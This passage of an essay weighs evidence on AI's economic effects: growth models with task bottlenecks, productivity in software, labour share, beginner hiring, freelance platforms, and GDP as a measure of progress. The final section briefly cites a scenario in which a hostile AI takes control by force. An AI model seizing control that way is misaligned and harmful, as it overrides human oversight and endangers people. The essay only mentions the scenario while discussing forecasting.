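| Cognitive work, by Davidson's estimate (half of GDP) | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |

The middle row shows Jones and Tonetti's headline result, that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18 percent (the formula gives nearer 19). The bottom right figure matches the fourfold limit in Davidson's full report. The same formula can therefore produce both forecasts, and the difference depends on how much of GDP is cognitive work and on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for substitution between labour and capital in general, not between tasks.

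The 18 percent is also low because it is calculated with everything else held fixed, including what the displaced workers do. If they all moved into physical work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, labour for the physical tasks would double and, with σ still at 0.3, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, but over a decade or two many people would change occupation or start out in a different one.

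Jones and Tonetti's full simulation lets workers move and lets automation speed up research. In the slow version, machines improve at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, which in practice means the model breaks down.

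That explosion happens only if AI and machines eventually do everything. If 5 percent of tasks always need a person, unlimited automation of the other 95 percent multiplies output by only 3.6 in the static formula. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

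One result suggests that GDP would be a poor way to track progress toward full automation. In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which 3 percent of tasks can never be automated with one in which all of them can. GDP is practically the same in both for the next 75 years.

### The case for explosive growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. People who expect explosive growth usually assume that AI will be able to replace people in every role, so human labour will no longer be a bottleneck. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (Inference Magazine) cites a paper by Epoch AI researchers who judged growth of over 30 percent a year "about as likely as not" in that case.

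In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once nothing is left for people to do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the last tasks will be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects this much earlier than Jones does, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, as he presented it in a talk, had growth of 13 percent.

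The optimists are probably right that AI will improve at cognitive work faster than the computer industry's past pace suggests. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, while the efficiency of AI algorithms alone seems to at least triple every year. For physical work, which makes up much of the rest of the economy, the industry's past pace may be about right or too fast.

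Inference Magazine takes a middle position, expecting AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth. It expects the figure to be probably near the lower end, because somebody has to be liable for what AI does and many jobs require both thinking and physical presence. It also notes that earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920.

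### What each statistic should do

The table sets out roughly what to expect if AI were actually doing the work, not merely able to.

| Statistic | AI does about 20 percent | AI does nearly 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | About a tenth higher, or more | Several times higher, then limited by machines and physical work |
| Workers' share of income | Up to 10 percentage points lower | Near zero if people have nothing essential left to do, but high if they do |
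| Employment in exposed occupations | Lower in some, higher where cheaper services attract more customers | Very low, except where customers want a person |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Lower for work AI can do, higher for work that complements it | Close to the cost of running AI |
| Hiring of beginners | Falls before total employment does | Almost stops for cognitive work |
| Demand for freelancers | Small, self-contained projects disappear | Nearly all remote projects disappear |

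### Productivity and workers' share of income

Software should be the first place to look for higher productivity, because AI does more of the work there than almost anywhere else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

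A bottleneck of ordinary size could produce that difference. Suppose writing code is a third of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved take as long as before. Each release then takes 79 percent as much time, so the same people can put out 27 percent more. Other explanations are possible, such as programmers making more but smaller changes. In either case, someone who measured only the code would greatly overestimate the gain in finished software, and that gain alone would understate what AI can do.

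Workers' share of income is harder to interpret. If firms paid AI companies what they used to pay people for a fifth of the work, workers' share of world income would fall from 50 percent to 40. But if AI became very cheap, firms and customers would spend the savings on other things, including work that people still do, so workers' share could fall less. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Farming once made up 90 percent of output but shrank to less than 1 percent after machines made food cheap.

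The past shows how weak the link between automation and income shares can be. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33 percent of all tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Over the same period, workers' share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. (They estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", so the exact percentages are shaky.)

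In the simulations, workers' share of income eventually falls to zero if AI and machines do everything, but rises to 100 percent if a few tasks always need people, because everything else comes to cost almost nothing. A sharp, lasting fall in that share would suggest that the last tasks needing people were being automated. A stable share would not show that little automation had happened.

### Jobs, pay and beginners

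Employment can stay steady even when AI does much of an occupation's work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons: customers may want a human, institutions may need someone to be accountable, and lower prices may attract enough new customers to keep the workers busy. Cash machines are the usual example of this last effect. They took over handing out cash but also made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers overall. OpenAI concludes that the early evidence on AI shows no simple pattern of displacement.

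The two most relevant American studies seem to contradict each other. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on where people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in payroll records up to September 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while pay had changed little and experienced workers had kept their jobs.

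Both findings on employment can be right. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 16 percent fall in their employment lowers the occupation's total by only 1.3 percent, which a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss. An effect should also appear first among beginners, because a firm can stop hiring juniors much more quickly and quietly than it can dismiss staff.

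Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result is the more convincing evidence of automation. They controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, and the result held when they excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

The wage result is more doubtful. It was strongest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and absent among top earners, although AI exposure tends to be higher in better-paid occupations. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and a return to normal wage growth could produce much the same pattern. Even if Edlich and Slok's estimate is correct, the lost income is $28 billion a year, or less than 0.3 percent of American pay.

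Neither study gives a figure for coverage. A 16 percent fall among beginners doesn't mean AI does 16 percent of their work, because firms may be holding back on hiring in anticipation of better AI, or giving the juniors' remaining tasks to senior staff. Both data sets also end in 2025, before the strongest current models came out.

### Freelance projects

Freelance markets should react faster than employment, since a client who no longer needs a freelancer just doesn't post the project. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an early study of 1.4 million listings, which found that by July 2023 demand for easily automated work had fallen 21 percent relative to manual work.

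According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on data from several freelance platforms, the number of projects on Upwork fell 19.1 percent in the first half of 2026, and the number of entry-level projects fell 29.3 percent. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. These are small, self-contained jobs, such as translating an ordinary document or designing a poster, which one would expect AI to take first. Among the categories the article lists, writing fell the most in 2025, by 32 percent.

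But a platform can lose business for reasons unrelated to AI, so comparisons between work more and less exposed to AI are better evidence than totals. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes such a comparison by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by only about 7 percent.

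Siddiq and Zhang also found that in the exposed categories, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. One would expect this if AI narrows the difference between a good freelancer and an average one. It could be an early sign of automation that doesn't appear in the number of projects, because clients are still hiring people.

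AI also creates freelance work. In the November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects of the same type posted in the same month. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, while hired freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying larger projects rather than paying more per hour. The study doesn't show that AI made the projects larger, since clients who ask for AI may already have had bigger plans.

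If automation were nearly complete, AI could do almost any project that a freelancer delivers as a file, and clients would have little reason to pay for 41 percent more human hours. A shrinking market for small jobs and a growing market for large, complicated projects fit partial automation much better.

### Whether to watch GDP at all

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues against using GDP to measure AI progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* accepts his main point that economic signs may appear only long after AI has dangerous capabilities. A company first has to release the system, then other firms have to reorganise around it, and then statisticians have to collect the results. If AI improved quickly enough, it could go from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks before the first 20 percent had much effect on output. Regulation could lengthen the delay. In Davidson's extreme case,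 rules keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a hostile AI takes control by force.

Davidson still reports GDP forecasts, for two reasons. GDP tends to rise with things that matter in themselves, such as military power and technological progress. Global GDP has also grown steadily for decades, at about 3 percent a year, and few things other than advanced AI could make it grow much faster. Its five-year average growth rate last exceeded 5 percent in 1974. If growth rose well above 5 percent when the world wasn't recovering from a war or disaster, AI would be the obvious cause.

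He therefore tracks how long growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has another measure, which avoids choosing particular growth rates. He calls a transition slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow transition, people would live through several years of startling but manageable growth before the most extreme changes. The economy now takes about 20 years to double, so neither measure shows a transition yet.

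GDP is also useful for checking large claims about how much work AI is already doing. If AI had taken over half of all cognitive work, output should be at least 40 percent higher, even if physical capital accounts for half of production. The exception is if the displaced workers were idle, in which case unemployment would be enormous. Neither has happened, so AI is not doing close to half of the work. We can't rule out from GDP that AI might be able to do half if firms had a year to reorganise around it.
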